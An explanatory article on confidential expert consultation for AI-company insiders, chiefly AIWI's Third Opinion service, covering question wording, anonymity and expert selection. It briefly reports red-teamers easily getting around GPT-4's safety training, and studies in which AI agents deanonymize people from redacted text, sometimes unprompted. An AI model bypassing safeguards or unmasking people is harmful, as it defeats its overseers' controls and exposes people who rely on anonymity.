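# Confidential expert consultation on AI safety concerns: choosing experts for a single case and combining their opinions by Delphi

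## Why AI company insiders seek outside experts, and how one service arranges it

Confidential expert consultation on AI safety concerns lets a person who works at or for an AI company (an insider) get an outside specialist's opinion on something worrying at work without revealing the company's secrets or their own identity. An intermediary receives the insider's question, helps to reword it, finds experts who know the subject and passes their answers back. If several experts answer the same question, the intermediary can also combine their judgements by a Delphi procedure, in which the experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

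The main documented example is Third Opinion, which the Berlin non-profit OAISIS launched in December 2024. OAISIS is now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Third Opinion serves people at frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What insiders see, and how unsure they are about it

*Third Opinion*, AIWI's guide for prospective users, covers possible concerns ranging from small to very large. At the small end, a company fails to follow up the findings of its red team (testers who try to make a model misbehave). At the large end, a company makes great progress in automating AI research without telling the public or setting up any internal oversight. Weak shutdown mechanisms, misleading safety claims, undisclosed lobbying and restrictive exit contracts fall in between.

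Few of these concerns can be settled by a rule. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI co-founder Karl Koch said that plainly illegal conduct is the easy case and that grey areas cause most of the trouble. His main example was internal deployment, where a company uses a model on its own projects, possibly well before any outside evaluator has examined it. One person in a senior safety role told AIWI that it was much harder to speak up because they could not judge how severe a risk was. Junior staff often rated this barrier lower. Koch suspected that this was because they work on more sharply defined problems, but said he might have spoken to too few people.

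AIWI has tried to measure the uncertainty with an anonymous survey of frontier company insiders, and Koch gave early results in the same episode. About half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% were unaware of the policy for reporting concerns that their company claims to have. No respondent had much confidence that a government would understand a report and act on it.

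The number of people who answered is unknown. Koch gave no sample size, and neither do AIWI's *AI Companies* and *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), both of which quote respondents. A rounded 55% could come from as few as 11 people (6 of 11), and 11 people could also produce "over 90%" (10 of 11) and "about half". With 11 respondents, a 95% confidence interval around the 55% would run from roughly 23% to 83%, compared with about 45% to 65% for 100 respondents.

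The sample was also not random. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company, shared the links through its own network and by approaching people directly, and later added a public call for responses. People already uneasy about their employer were probably more likely to answer. But people within reach of a whistleblowing group's network are also more likely than most to have heard of a support organisation, so the sample should overstate awareness of these organisations. That makes the 90% figure the most believable of the three, at least as a sign that awareness is low.

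A second survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only someone inside those companies could answer. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and had promised a report, but had released no results.

### Why not simply ask someone?

In many jobs, an unsure employee would call a knowledgeable friend. At an AI company, that call can breach a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing the employer's confidential information, and the penalties can be heavy. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that those terms would have stopped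 former staff from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious AI risks.

Fear of retaliation is the other deterrent, and retaliation can be subtler than dismissal. One respondent quoted by AIWI expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official reporting channels. Another was uncomfortable even asking what the procedures were. In the United States, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, although state laws and industry-specific statutes cover some of them. AI-specific protection is newer, and The Information reported that both California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require it.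 But such laws protect people who report. An employee who contacts an academic to find out whether there is anything to report probably has a much weaker claim to protection, and may have broken a contract by doing so.

Insiders cannot always ask a colleague either. Labenz, the podcast's host, recalled a departing OpenAI employee saying that secrecy was so strict that people who worked next to each other often could not tell each other what they were working on. The people best able to judge a concern may therefore be outside the company, and they are the people an insider is least free to talk to.

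### Asking for advice and blowing the whistle

Koch divides whistleblowing into three channels: internal reporting to a manager, a compliance office or the board; external reporting to a regulator; and going public, usually through the press. In each case the insider discloses information about suspected wrongdoing so that somebody will put it right. Someone who asks for advice is instead seeking information. They disclose none of the underlying facts, and afterwards they are free to report, to argue the point with colleagues or to drop the matter.

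The distinction is clear in principle but easy to miss in practice, because most whistleblowing starts with a concern raised internally. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards to people who report financial misconduct, and three-quarters of the recipients had first tried to settle the matter inside their organisations, according to 2021 figures cited by AIWI. Of the six named cases in AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*, four began internally and went outside later. Koch's impression is that people who take a worry one level above their manager rarely think of themselves as whistleblowers yet, but as doing their jobs, so it does not occur to them to look for help. Advice has to reach them at about this stage to make a difference.

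Internal channels have changed since the survey. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running reports through its legal team, which would also defend the company. By January 2026, OpenAI had a new policy that puts its compliance team in charge. OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, according to an article by the journalist Rocket Drew excerpted in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances*.

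Insiders can now also report to a regulator through a specialised system that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office must confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it is responsible for the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Commission said that from 2 August 2026 EU law would protect people against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

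AIWI noted that insiders could use the EU channel anonymously to find out whether a concern is well founded, so to some extent the channel can serve for advice as well as reporting. However, the recipient is an authority that can investigate the company. An insider who is only half convinced that something is wrong, and who may like and trust their employer, has reason to want an answer from someone without that power.

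### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 tests

Labenz once needed that kind of answer himself, before any such service existed, as he recounted in his interview with Koch for The Cognitive Revolution. In late 2022 he was an OpenAI customer with early access to the then-unreleased GPT-4, and its abilities startled him. He asked whether OpenAI had a safety review, learned that it did, and joined the red team.

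Labenz found that there were perhaps two dozen testers, who got little guidance and no feedback on what they reported. OpenAI then gave them a version with safety training and told them to expect it to refuse requests in the prohibited categories. They easily got around the safety training. Labenz did not think GPT-4 itself was powerful enough to do irreversible harm, but he was alarmed that capability had jumped so far while control seemed not to have progressed at all. When he asked whether there was a launch date, and whether the model had to reach some standard of control before release, OpenAI's staff would not say.

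Labenz thought about going to the press, but worried that publicity would only draw more money into AI. Instead he described the situation to friends who worked on AI safety and asked whether it seemed serious, and they said it did. One suggested he go to OpenAI's non-profit board, since it governed the company. Labenz told his contacts at OpenAI what he planned, then spoke to a board member. The board member said they were confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which Labenz took as a bad sign.

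OpenAI removed Labenz from the testing programme almost immediately, saying that he had talked to people outside the company, which he had never hidden. It is unclear whether this broke any contract, because OpenAI had failed to have him sign a non-disclosure agreement when he joined, although he knew that it did not want him talking. He had also begun to help METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's staff told him that when METR's access came up for renewal, they would consider whom it worked with and whether those people could be trusted, which he understood as a threat.

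Labenz used two of the three channels: internal whistleblowing when he approached the board, and consultation when he talked with friends. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was the consultation. Labenz says he would have used Third Opinion had it existed, and that this would have removed the stated reason. He concedes that OpenAI might still have dropped him for going over people's heads.

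This is one man's account of a dispute, and he is not neutral about the service, because he has given AIWI modest donations, fundraising help and some volunteer work. He also describes his case as mild, since he had no salary or equity at stake. He probably could not have conveyed all of his worry in an anonymous question. He could have asked how many testers a developer should recruit before a major release, and how much it should tell them, without mentioning GPT-4. But he would have found it far harder to describe the size of the leap in capability without revealing that an unreleased model existed.

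A few weeks after Labenz's dismissal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and he saw that the company had better controls than it had shown its testers and was releasing a weaker model first. His impression had been "way worse" than the reality, mostly because nobody would answer his questions. Neither his friends nor a panel of independent experts could have corrected it, since none of them knew OpenAI's plans.

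### Third Opinion from submission to deletion

Koch began working on whistleblowing because he worried about arms races. He reasoned that AI companies will find it hard to cooperate if they cannot check one another's statements about speed and safety, and that insiders are one of the few sources of checkable information. He had been a volunteer researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then a management consultant and software entrepreneur. He leads AIWI with Maximilian Nebl, who handles technology and security. AIWI dates its founding to early 2024. Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a long-established German support group, hosts it.

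During 2024 Koch spoke with about 170 AI governance researchers and a smaller number of insiders. The question of how to get an expert's view of a concern without making a disclosure came up repeatedly. The founders developed Third Opinion with one of the former OpenAI employees who had spoken out that year, and announced it on 12 December in OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). In the announcement, William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer who had testified in the US Senate, endorsed it as a safe way to get independent guidance.

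The service is free. Insiders first check their question against four conditions. It must relate to the development or deployment of frontier models. The insider must suspect conduct against the public interest, now or in future. The concern must not be public yet, and the insider must be worried about approaching experts directly. AIWI illustrates the next steps with a fictional employee, Tom, at a fictional company, Omega AI Labs.

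Tom notices that his company does not publish its evals, the tests that measure what its models can do. He suspects that a firm of its size should, but wonders whether he is overreacting, and he does not want outsiders to learn of the practice. Using his own computer and Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, he opens Third Opinion's submission form and asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" The system gives him login details. AIWI keeps no email address for him and cannot notify him of a reply, so he has to check back, which he does two days later.

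AIWI's team offers Tom an anonymous call, and they rework his question together. His first wording called for a yes or no from people who know nothing about Omega. In the new version, he asks which considerations should decide whether a lab publishes its evals, when it should or should not do so, and what leading labs have done in public. This is a threshold question, meaning a question about the conditions under which a practice becomes worrying. Tom can privately apply the answer to facts he has never disclosed.

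Tom would like the opinions of two independent researchers he knows of on the topic, and AIWI knows of a third. AIWI then approaches all three and shows them the question only after they accept its confidentiality terms. Over three weeks, it collects their answers and passes them to Tom through the same system. He can send follow-up questions, which AIWI relays.

In the service's own example story, Tom then uses the guidance to persuade his team to change its policy, and no regulator or journalist hears of it. An insider who remains worried can ask AIWI for an introduction to a support organisation, where they can share confidential facts under legal privilege, the rule that shields certain communications with a lawyer from compelled disclosure. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or sooner if the insider wants.

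By July 2026 the organisation had linked this last stage more closely to the first. In *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI offers to introduce the experts from the consultation to the insider's lawyers, where the law permits, because those lawyers may know whistleblowing law well but very little about machine learning. It also offers to help find money for legal costs. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert for every question or that an expert's assessment will be right.

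### The Delphi round and the missing record

In the week after the launch, OAISIS described how it selects experts in one sentence: "We identify relevant experts together with the assistance seeker", its term for the insider. It added that the consultation could include a Delphi round if "sufficient time is available and all parties consent". Both conditions are demanding. Tom's single round of answers took three weeks, so a second at the same pace would bring the wait to about six. The insider and every expert must consent, and each expert must accept that the others will read their reasoning, even if it is unsigned. OAISIS did not say how many experts a round would need, who would write the summary between rounds or what would count as agreement.

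AIWI's later descriptions of the process, a full one that was online in August 2025 and a shorter one from July 2026, don't mention the Delphi round. Tom's three researchers answer separately, and nothing in the example suggests that they see one another's views. As documented, AIWI relays individual opinions to the insider, who has to reconcile them if they conflict.

There are no public reports of Third Opinion running a Delphi round, and no public figures on its ordinary consultations, such as how many questions it has received, how many were matched with an expert, how long the answers took, or what insiders did with them. AIWI's *Research and News*, which lists the organisation's output up to July 2026, contains no report on the service's cases. AIWI recommends Third Opinion to insiders who want to clarify a concern, but does not say the service played a part in any of the 22 whistleblower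 cases AIWI had collected by March 2026.

Some of this silence is by design. AIWI deletes its conversations and has promised users that it will do nothing with their questions without consent. Koch guesses that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, and that the number of truly critical cases might be in the dozens. With so few people involved, even a brief anonymised case history could identify its source. As Labenz remarked to Koch, nobody would call if everything were going well, so a low usage figure would be hard to interpret anyway.

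A yearly total, however, would reveal much less than a case history. AIWI calls on AI companies to publish how many reports their internal systems receive and resolve, and how satisfied the people who made the reports were, but it has not published the equivalent figures for Third Opinion.

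## Asking about a concern without revealing secrets

A confidential question is one that an insider asks because of non-public facts, without stating those facts. The wording has to protect the employer's confidential information, the employer's name and the insider's identity, and protecting one does not protect the others. For example, a question about whether an AI company may train models on its customers' private messages names nobody, but an expert who has never heard of the practice will suspect that some company has started it. The question "I am one of four people who test models for dangerous capabilities at my company. Who should my team report to?" contains no trade secret, but someone who knows the industry could probably guess the company and narrow the sender down to four people.

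### Third Opinion's rules and question forms

AIWI seems to apply Third Opinion's four eligibility conditions loosely. It encourages people to submit questions even if they are unsure, and one of its sample questions is about non-disparagement agreements, which have little to do with developing or deploying a model.

AIWI has insiders test the wording separately, by imagining whether a knowledgeable team member who read the question could tell where it came from. This standard is demanding because a teammate knows who works on what and who has been complaining, which an outside expert usually doesn't. Within that limit, AIWI wants the question to be as specific as possible, since a vague question tends to get a generic answer or none.

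AIWI offers templates for three forms of question. An insider whose company releases models without fixing the problems its red team found could use any of them:

- Threshold: "How serious does an unresolved red-team finding have to be before a developer should delay a release? What else does the answer depend on?"
- Benchmark: "What have leading AI companies published about how they follow up red-team findings? What would be far below standard?"
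- Evaluation: "How worrying would it be if a developer released a model with a third of its serious red-team findings unresolved?"

The evaluation question would get the most direct answer, but it reveals the most, since a reader will wonder where "a third" came from. The benchmark question reveals very little, but AIWI warns that experts can answer it only from public information, which is a serious limit for practices that companies rarely describe, such as internal deployment. With the threshold question, the insider gets a standard and makes the comparison in private.

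### Rewording a question about OpenAI's exit agreements

The non-disparagement terms that OpenAI pressed departing staff to accept until May 2024 are a good test of these forms because the documents are now public. In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose any vested units (its form of equity). Keeping those units was the employee's only compensation for signing. Anyone who signed could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or immediate family. The release also counted the company's policies, practices and contract provisions as proprietary information.

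The real deadline could be much shorter than 60 days. Vox reviewed two cases in which the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the provision dated from 2019, so departing employees had faced this decision for about five years before outsiders heard of it.

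The table starts with the question such an employee would naturally ask, and each later wording is more abstract. The first three wordings are invented. The fourth paraphrases AIWI's sample question, and the last paraphrases one OAISIS gave in the week after the service launched.

| Wording | What it newly hides | What the expert loses |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI says I will lose my vested equity unless I sign a lifetime non-disparagement agreement this week. Is that legal?" | Nothing | Nothing |
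| "My AI company says I will lose my vested equity unless I sign a lifetime non-disparagement agreement this week. Is that legal?" | The employer's name | The chance to look up how this company's equity works |
| "Can a company make people sign a lifetime non-disparagement agreement to keep vested equity?" | That the sender is leaving an AI company now | The one-week deadline, and the industry |
| Which non-disparagement terms are worrying, unusual or possibly illegal, especially in an exit agreement that affects vested equity? | That any company is making this particular threat | What the company threatens, and what it offers in return |
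| Which non-disparagement terms are standard in Silicon Valley, and which would be unacceptable or illegal, especially in an exit agreement? | Any connection with equity | The fact that made the agreement abnormal |

The second wording is hardly safer than the first, because few people leave frontier AI companies in any given week. The third could identify the employer even though it looks anonymous, because what made the practice worth asking about also made it recognisable. Vox described such provisions as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, and a colleague at OpenAI would probably have recognised this one at once. AIWI's wording reduces this problem by mentioning vested equity as a topic without describing the threat.

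An insider who asked AIWI's version would probably have got a useful answer about what is normal. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the Californian lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called threatening to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Her judgement applies to any company, so the insider could have compared it with their own exit papers.

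Legality is harder to judge without seeing the documents. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had not seen the contracts thought the agreement "completely unenforceable", with two caveats. The commenter argued that contract law generally does not let one side add new terms without promising something in return. But OpenAI relied in its exit letter on a clause in the employee's earlier equity agreements, and a careful lawyer would want to read that clause first. The lawyer would also want to know that the release let former staff give information to government agencies, since a release without that exception would be much easier to call unlawful. Some relevant facts were unavailable even to the insider, such as whether OpenAI had ever carried out the threat. CNBC (2024) saw a memo in which the company said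 it had not.

### How many people could have asked?

The anonymity set of a question is the group of people who could have sent it, judging by what it says. Koch guessed that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, so this example starts with a group of 3,000. Each bit of identifying information halves the group, so singling out one person takes log₂(3,000), or about 11.6 bits.

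A detail that is true of a fraction *p* of the group reveals log₂(1/*p*) bits of information about the sender's identity. A detail true of one person in eight therefore reveals three bits and narrows a group of 3,000 to 375. A second detail, true of one in 15, would leave 25 people, and a third, true of one in 25, would leave only one. Three details like these, such as the sender's company, their speciality and a meeting they attended, fit easily into one sentence.

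The employer is much easier to identify than the sender. AIWI's second survey covers six companies, and picking out one of six takes only 2.6 bits of information, so one distinctive fact about how a company operates can identify it. The third wording in the table could have exposed OpenAI while leaving the sender hidden among everyone who had seen its exit papers.

This arithmetic treats the details as independent, but they are usually correlated. Suppose one person in eight works on safety and one in 15 tests models for dangerous capabilities. Multiplying the fractions leaves 25 of the 3,000 people. But if all the testers work on safety, the first detail adds nothing to the second, and 200 people remain. Correlation can also leave fewer people than multiplying suggests. If the sender's company employs one person in eight but has only five testers, revealing both company and job leaves five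 people instead of 25. Counting the people who fit every detail in the question is safer than multiplying fractions.

The people in the anonymity set are also not equally likely to have asked. Most whistleblowers raise the matter internally first, so a manager who sees the question will think of whoever brought up the subject recently, and being one of 25 people in the set gives that person little protection.

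AI has made it cheap to identify people from anonymized text. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own agent on 33 interviews from the same collection. The agent named a scientist for 11 interviews and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names to be correct. In their experiments, a search cost between $1 and $4 per person.

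A question of two or three sentences contains far less information than an interview about someone's research, so these success rates probably overstate the danger. But those agents had to search the whole web, while someone trying to identify an AI insider can start from a few thousand names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes link clues to a real person even when nobody asked them to. So an expert who gives a confidential question to an AI agent for background research could get an unwanted guess about who sent it.

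Writing style can also reveal who wrote a text. In April 2026, Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from text she had never published, including a passage of only 125 words. She conceded, as quoted in Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, that much of her writing is public and that the text was clearly the start of a political column, which narrowed the list of likely authors. But Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result despite being, by his own description, one of the most minor personalities on the internet.

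AIWI advises insiders to run their question through a language model on their own computer to remove their writing style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes a more elaborate tool for news articles, which estimates how easily a reader could identify the author and helps the author find safer wording. With Third Opinion, style is probably a smaller problem than content, because AIWI's staff help rewrite the question before any expert sees it.

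The employer is the most worrying reader because it can compare the question with years of its staff's messages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team feeds news stories about its internal affairs into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system finds files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A good confidential question contains no internal facts, but an employer can still search messages for its topic. Anyone applying AIWI's test should therefore assume that the knowledgeable team member can search everyone's messages.

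### Does an abstract answer settle the concrete concern?

When an insider applies a general answer to a particular case, they rely on three premises:

1. The expert is right that practices with certain features are worrying, or that they are not.
2. The practice at the insider's company has those features.
3. Nothing the insider left out would change the answer.

If all three premises are true, the insider has an answer about their own company. The expert can vouch for the first, and only the insider can check the second. The third is the weakest because the expert does not know what the insider left out, and the insider may not know which omissions matter.

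The last wording in the table shows how this approach can fail. Asked about standard terms, an employment lawyer might reasonably reply that a company will often pay departing staff to promise not to disparage it, and that such an agreement is unremarkable if it allows reports to the authorities. OpenAI's release contained that promise and allowed those reports, so an insider could have concluded that it was normal. That conclusion would have been wrong, because employees were getting only equity they had already earned. The lawyer's answer would have been correct, and the insider would have matched it to the features in the question, but the question left out what employees got in return.

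A threshold question works better because the expert has to say what the answer depends on. A good lawyer would then mention what the employee gets in return. But experts can list only the conditions they think of, and they are less likely to think of a term that hardly any company uses.

The insider can also misapply the expert's answer to the facts. Vox reported that when one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that he could be excluded from future opportunities to sell it. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, this could make the equity nearly worthless to him for years. An insider who had learned only that cancelling vested equity is abnormal might have thought the new threat was acceptable.

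When a concern is technical, the detail that determines how serious it is may be the one the insider has to keep secret. Suppose an expert thinks it is acceptable for a company to use an untested model internally, as long as the model cannot change the code used to train its successors. An insider whose company has given its model that access cannot reveal this. If the insider asks only how worrying untested internal use is, the expert may say it is not very worrying. The insider will learn that this answer doesn't apply to their company only if the expert states the condition.

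The insider can always ask which facts would reverse the answer without becoming easier to identify. AIWI's evaluation template includes a similar question about what would make the behaviour more or less worrying. Follow-up questions also help, but each one may add a detail that, combined with everything the insider has already said, narrows the set of people they could be.

### The rule for lawyers

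Lawyers have a similar problem, since they often want a colleague's opinion on a case but owe their client confidentiality. The American Bar Association addressed it in Formal Opinion 98-411 (1998). *Can We Talk?* (Moss and Bridge, 1999) explains that under this opinion a lawyer may put a purely legal, anonymous or hypothetical question to a lawyer at another firm without asking the client. The lawyer needs the client's explicit consent if the colleague could foreseeably connect the facts with the client later and the facts might harm or embarrass the client.

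Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a lawyer may discuss a client's case as a hypothetical only if there is "no reasonable likelihood" that the listener can work out who the client is or what situation is involved. The association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024) applies this test to email discussion groups and extends it to what a reader could infer "then or later".

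"Later" is an important addition because an expert who answered a question about vested equity and non-disparagement in April 2024 could have guessed where it came from in May, when Vox published its story. AIWI's test covers the more dangerous reader, a teammate rather than an outside listener, but it does not mention the passage of time.

The association also shows how much a general question can reveal. If a lawyer asks a discussion group whether police may search a garbage bin outside a house without a warrant, readers can infer that police searched a client's bin and found evidence that the lawyer wants to exclude. Experts can make similar inferences from anything they receive through Third Opinion. Its eligibility conditions are public, so an expert can assume that the sender probably works in frontier AI and suspects their own organisation of something not yet known.

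The association warns that hypotheticals are especially risky for lawyers with only one client, such as a company's in-house counsel, and for lawyers in small, closely connected legal communities. An AI insider typically has one employer and works in a small field, so by the lawyers' standard many AI insiders should be very cautious. However, these warnings concern discussion groups with unknown readers. Third Opinion more closely resembles a private consultation with a chosen colleague, and the 1998 opinion is more permissive about those.

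The biggest difference is that when a hypothetical is not enough, a lawyer can ask the client for permission to say more, while an insider can hardly ask their employer. The Colorado Bar Association's *Ethical Duties Pertaining to Lawyers Consulting Other Lawyers About a Client’s Matter* (2019) accepts that a lawyer may have to reveal facts about the case to get useful guidance, and Moss and Bridge point out that the lawyer may not know in advance which facts the colleague will need. Insiders can, however, tell their own lawyer the facts under legal privilege, and AIWI also accepts questions from attorneys who want an expert's view. A lawyer who knows the whole story could help word the question and notice when an answer depends on a fact the question left out.

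## Choosing experts for a single case

AIWI probably won't know the right expert when a question arrives. It recruits people for each question and doesn't publish a list of those who have helped, to protect their privacy.

Suppose Ana, an engineer, works at an AI company that has publicly promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons. The company is about to release an updated model without running the test, because its managers think the update is too small to matter. Ana doubts this, but she is not a biologist.

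### Four ways to find an expert

One option is to recruit experts for Ana's case, and another is to use a standing roster, a fixed group of people who have agreed in advance to advise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a standing body of this kind, though it does not take questions from insiders. The UN's *Panel Members* lists all 40 of the panel's experts, whose backgrounds range from core technical work to policy and ethics.

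A commercial expert network has a larger membership and charges clients for consultations. Guidepoint's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) describe a network of practitioners, professionals and academics, and allow the company to remove a member immediately for breaking the rules. The last option is an open call, in which someone posts the question publicly and waits for volunteers.

| Method | Speed | Fit | Secrecy | Accountability |
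|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting for the case | Slow (three weeks in AIWI's example) | Potentially very close | Only people who accept the terms see the question | Depends on the intermediary, since outsiders cannot see who answered |
| Standing roster | Fast, if members have time | Limited to the members' fields | Members can accept terms in advance, but an employer may know who they are | Outsiders can check public names and interests |
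| Commercial network | Probably fastest | Wide, especially on industry practice | The network may keep records of the client and the topic | Contracts, with expulsion for breaches |
| Open call | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | The employer can read the question | Almost none |

An open call would be reckless for Ana because her managers would recognise a public question about skipping biological tests, especially just before a release. It might not get her a good answer either, since volunteers may respond without knowing the relevant facts, like the forum commenter who judged OpenAI's exit agreement without having seen it.

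Recruiting experts specifically for Ana's case gives her the best fit and the most secrecy, but it may be too slow if the release is a week away. She also has to rely heavily on AIWI's judgement, since no outsider can check whether AIWI chose well.

### Splitting one concern into four questions

No single expert is likely to know everything that Ana needs. Her concern contains at least four questions, and each suits a different kind of person:

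- Technical: "How much can further training change a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and when does an earlier test result stop being informative?" This needs someone who builds such tests, and probably a biologist who knows which laboratory steps are hard.
- Ethical: "When is it wrong to break a public safety promise if the people breaking it believe the risk is small?" A philosopher who works on risk or professional ethics could answer this.
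- Governance: "Who should be able to waive a promised test, and whom should they have to tell?" A researcher who studies release decisions would know the AI side. Someone from aviation or drug regulation might know more about waivers.
- Legal: "When does failing to carry out a published safety commitment break the law?" The lawyer has to know the right country's law, so Ana may have to reveal a jurisdiction.

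AIWI covers all four areas. Its topics include the adequacy of testing protocols, adherence to public commitments, the effectiveness of safety oversight, and regulatory compliance. OAISIS likewise said in a December 2024 post, *Launching Third Opinion*, that experts could have technical, ethical, governance or legal backgrounds, depending on the case.

Splitting the concern between experts also helps keep it confidential, because neither the biologist nor the lawyer can easily reconstruct the whole story. The biologist does not need to hear about a broken promise, and the lawyer does not need to know what the test was for.

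The drawback is that the answers depend on one another. If the update could hardly have changed the model's biological abilities, breaking the promise looks less serious. Asking the technical question first and then the ethical one would roughly double the wait. Sending all four questions at once would be faster, and the ethicist could give two answers, one assuming the update is almost certainly harmless and one assuming it may not be.

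Ana may not need all four. If she would object to any broken safety promise, however small the risk, the technical answer will not change what she does, so she should spend her effort on the governance and legal questions.

### What could "vetted" mean?

*Launching Third Opinion* promised "carefully vetted expert consultation" but gave no criteria. In its press release that month, OAISIS said it vetted the questions, and described the experts as trusted and independent. By July 2026, AIWI was describing its network of attorneys as "vetted" and the experts as "tailored to your specific question".

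Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* names impartiality, competence and professionalism as the qualities that outside evaluators of AI systems need. For a single case, an intermediary could check five things that are more specific than these qualities.

The first is relevant work. Someone who has published on AI and biology in general may never have built or run a test like the one Ana's company skipped. AIWI says its experts are at the top of their fields and have very likely already worked on the insider's question or a related one, but it does not say how it checks this.

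Recent knowledge matters almost as much, because AI changes fast. In a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters, most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that, in a survey that ended in May 2026, experts and forecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. An expert who last looked closely at AI models two years ago could wrongly reassure Ana. AIWI has no published rule about recency, though people who are already working on a question are more likely to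 be up to date.

AIWI defines an independent expert as one with no job or other meaningful involvement at an organisation related to the insider's. It asks insiders what type of organisation they work for so that it can check this. It relies on its confidentiality terms for experts' discretion. Accepting those terms is weaker evidence of discretion than a record of keeping secrets, but asking others about an expert's record would tell more people that AIWI was recruiting.

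The last quality is willingness to state uncertainty, and AIWI's guide contains nothing about selecting for it. Its section for experts mentions only one kind of answer to avoid, which is advice to break a contract. An intermediary could easily ask every candidate how confident they are and what would change their mind. A biologist who replies that the update is "obviously fine" without asking what the further training involved would be a poor choice for Ana.

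### Nominating candidates systematically

People usually begin a search for experts with their own contacts, who tend to resemble them. Okoli and Pawlowski (2004), in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool*, set out a five-step procedure to reduce this bias. Their example is a study of online commerce in sub-Saharan Africa:

1. Write down the relevant disciplines, organisations and literature, without naming any individuals. This makes it harder to overlook a whole class of expert.
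2. Fill in names under each heading, starting with personal contacts and then searching directories and publications.
3. Ask those people to nominate others, and collect details of everyone's qualifications. Okoli and Pawlowski expected about 200 names by this point.
4. Sort the names by discipline. Each member of the research team ranks them separately, and the team then reconciles the rankings.
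5. Invite people in order of rank until each panel is full. They aimed for 10 to 18 members per panel.

Ana needs perhaps three to six people, so the full procedure would be excessive, but the first step is still useful and takes little effort. If an intermediary wrote down "people who build biological tests for AI models" and "people who have run waiver systems in other industries" before thinking of names, it would be less likely to send everything to the AI safety researchers it already knows.

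The third step is riskier. Okoli and Pawlowski described their study to the people they asked for nominations, and an intermediary that did the same would spread news of the concern. It could avoid this by collecting nominations for broad fields when it has no open case. AIWI would then already have a list of people to approach when Ana's question arrived, without having told anyone outside about the skipped test.

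### Should the insider help choose?

AIWI and the insider choose the experts together. AIWI says the insider probably knows best who is suited to the question, especially in technical fields. Ana may know that the update included a lot of new biological training data, and that she therefore needs an expert who has studied how such data changes a model. AIWI would not know to look for such an expert unless she suggested it. She may also know that an apparently independent researcher is close friends with her manager.

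The objection is that insiders may pick people who will agree with them, even without being dishonest. An alarmed employee has probably been reading the researchers who alarmed them, so those names come to mind. An employee who hopes everything is fine may think first of well-known optimists. In AIWI's example, Tom proposes two of the three experts, so his nominees could outvote AIWI's.

Like-minded experts also give less information than the same number of independent experts. Suppose *n* experts are equally reliable and the insider averages their answers. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the panel is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. For example, three experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent experts.

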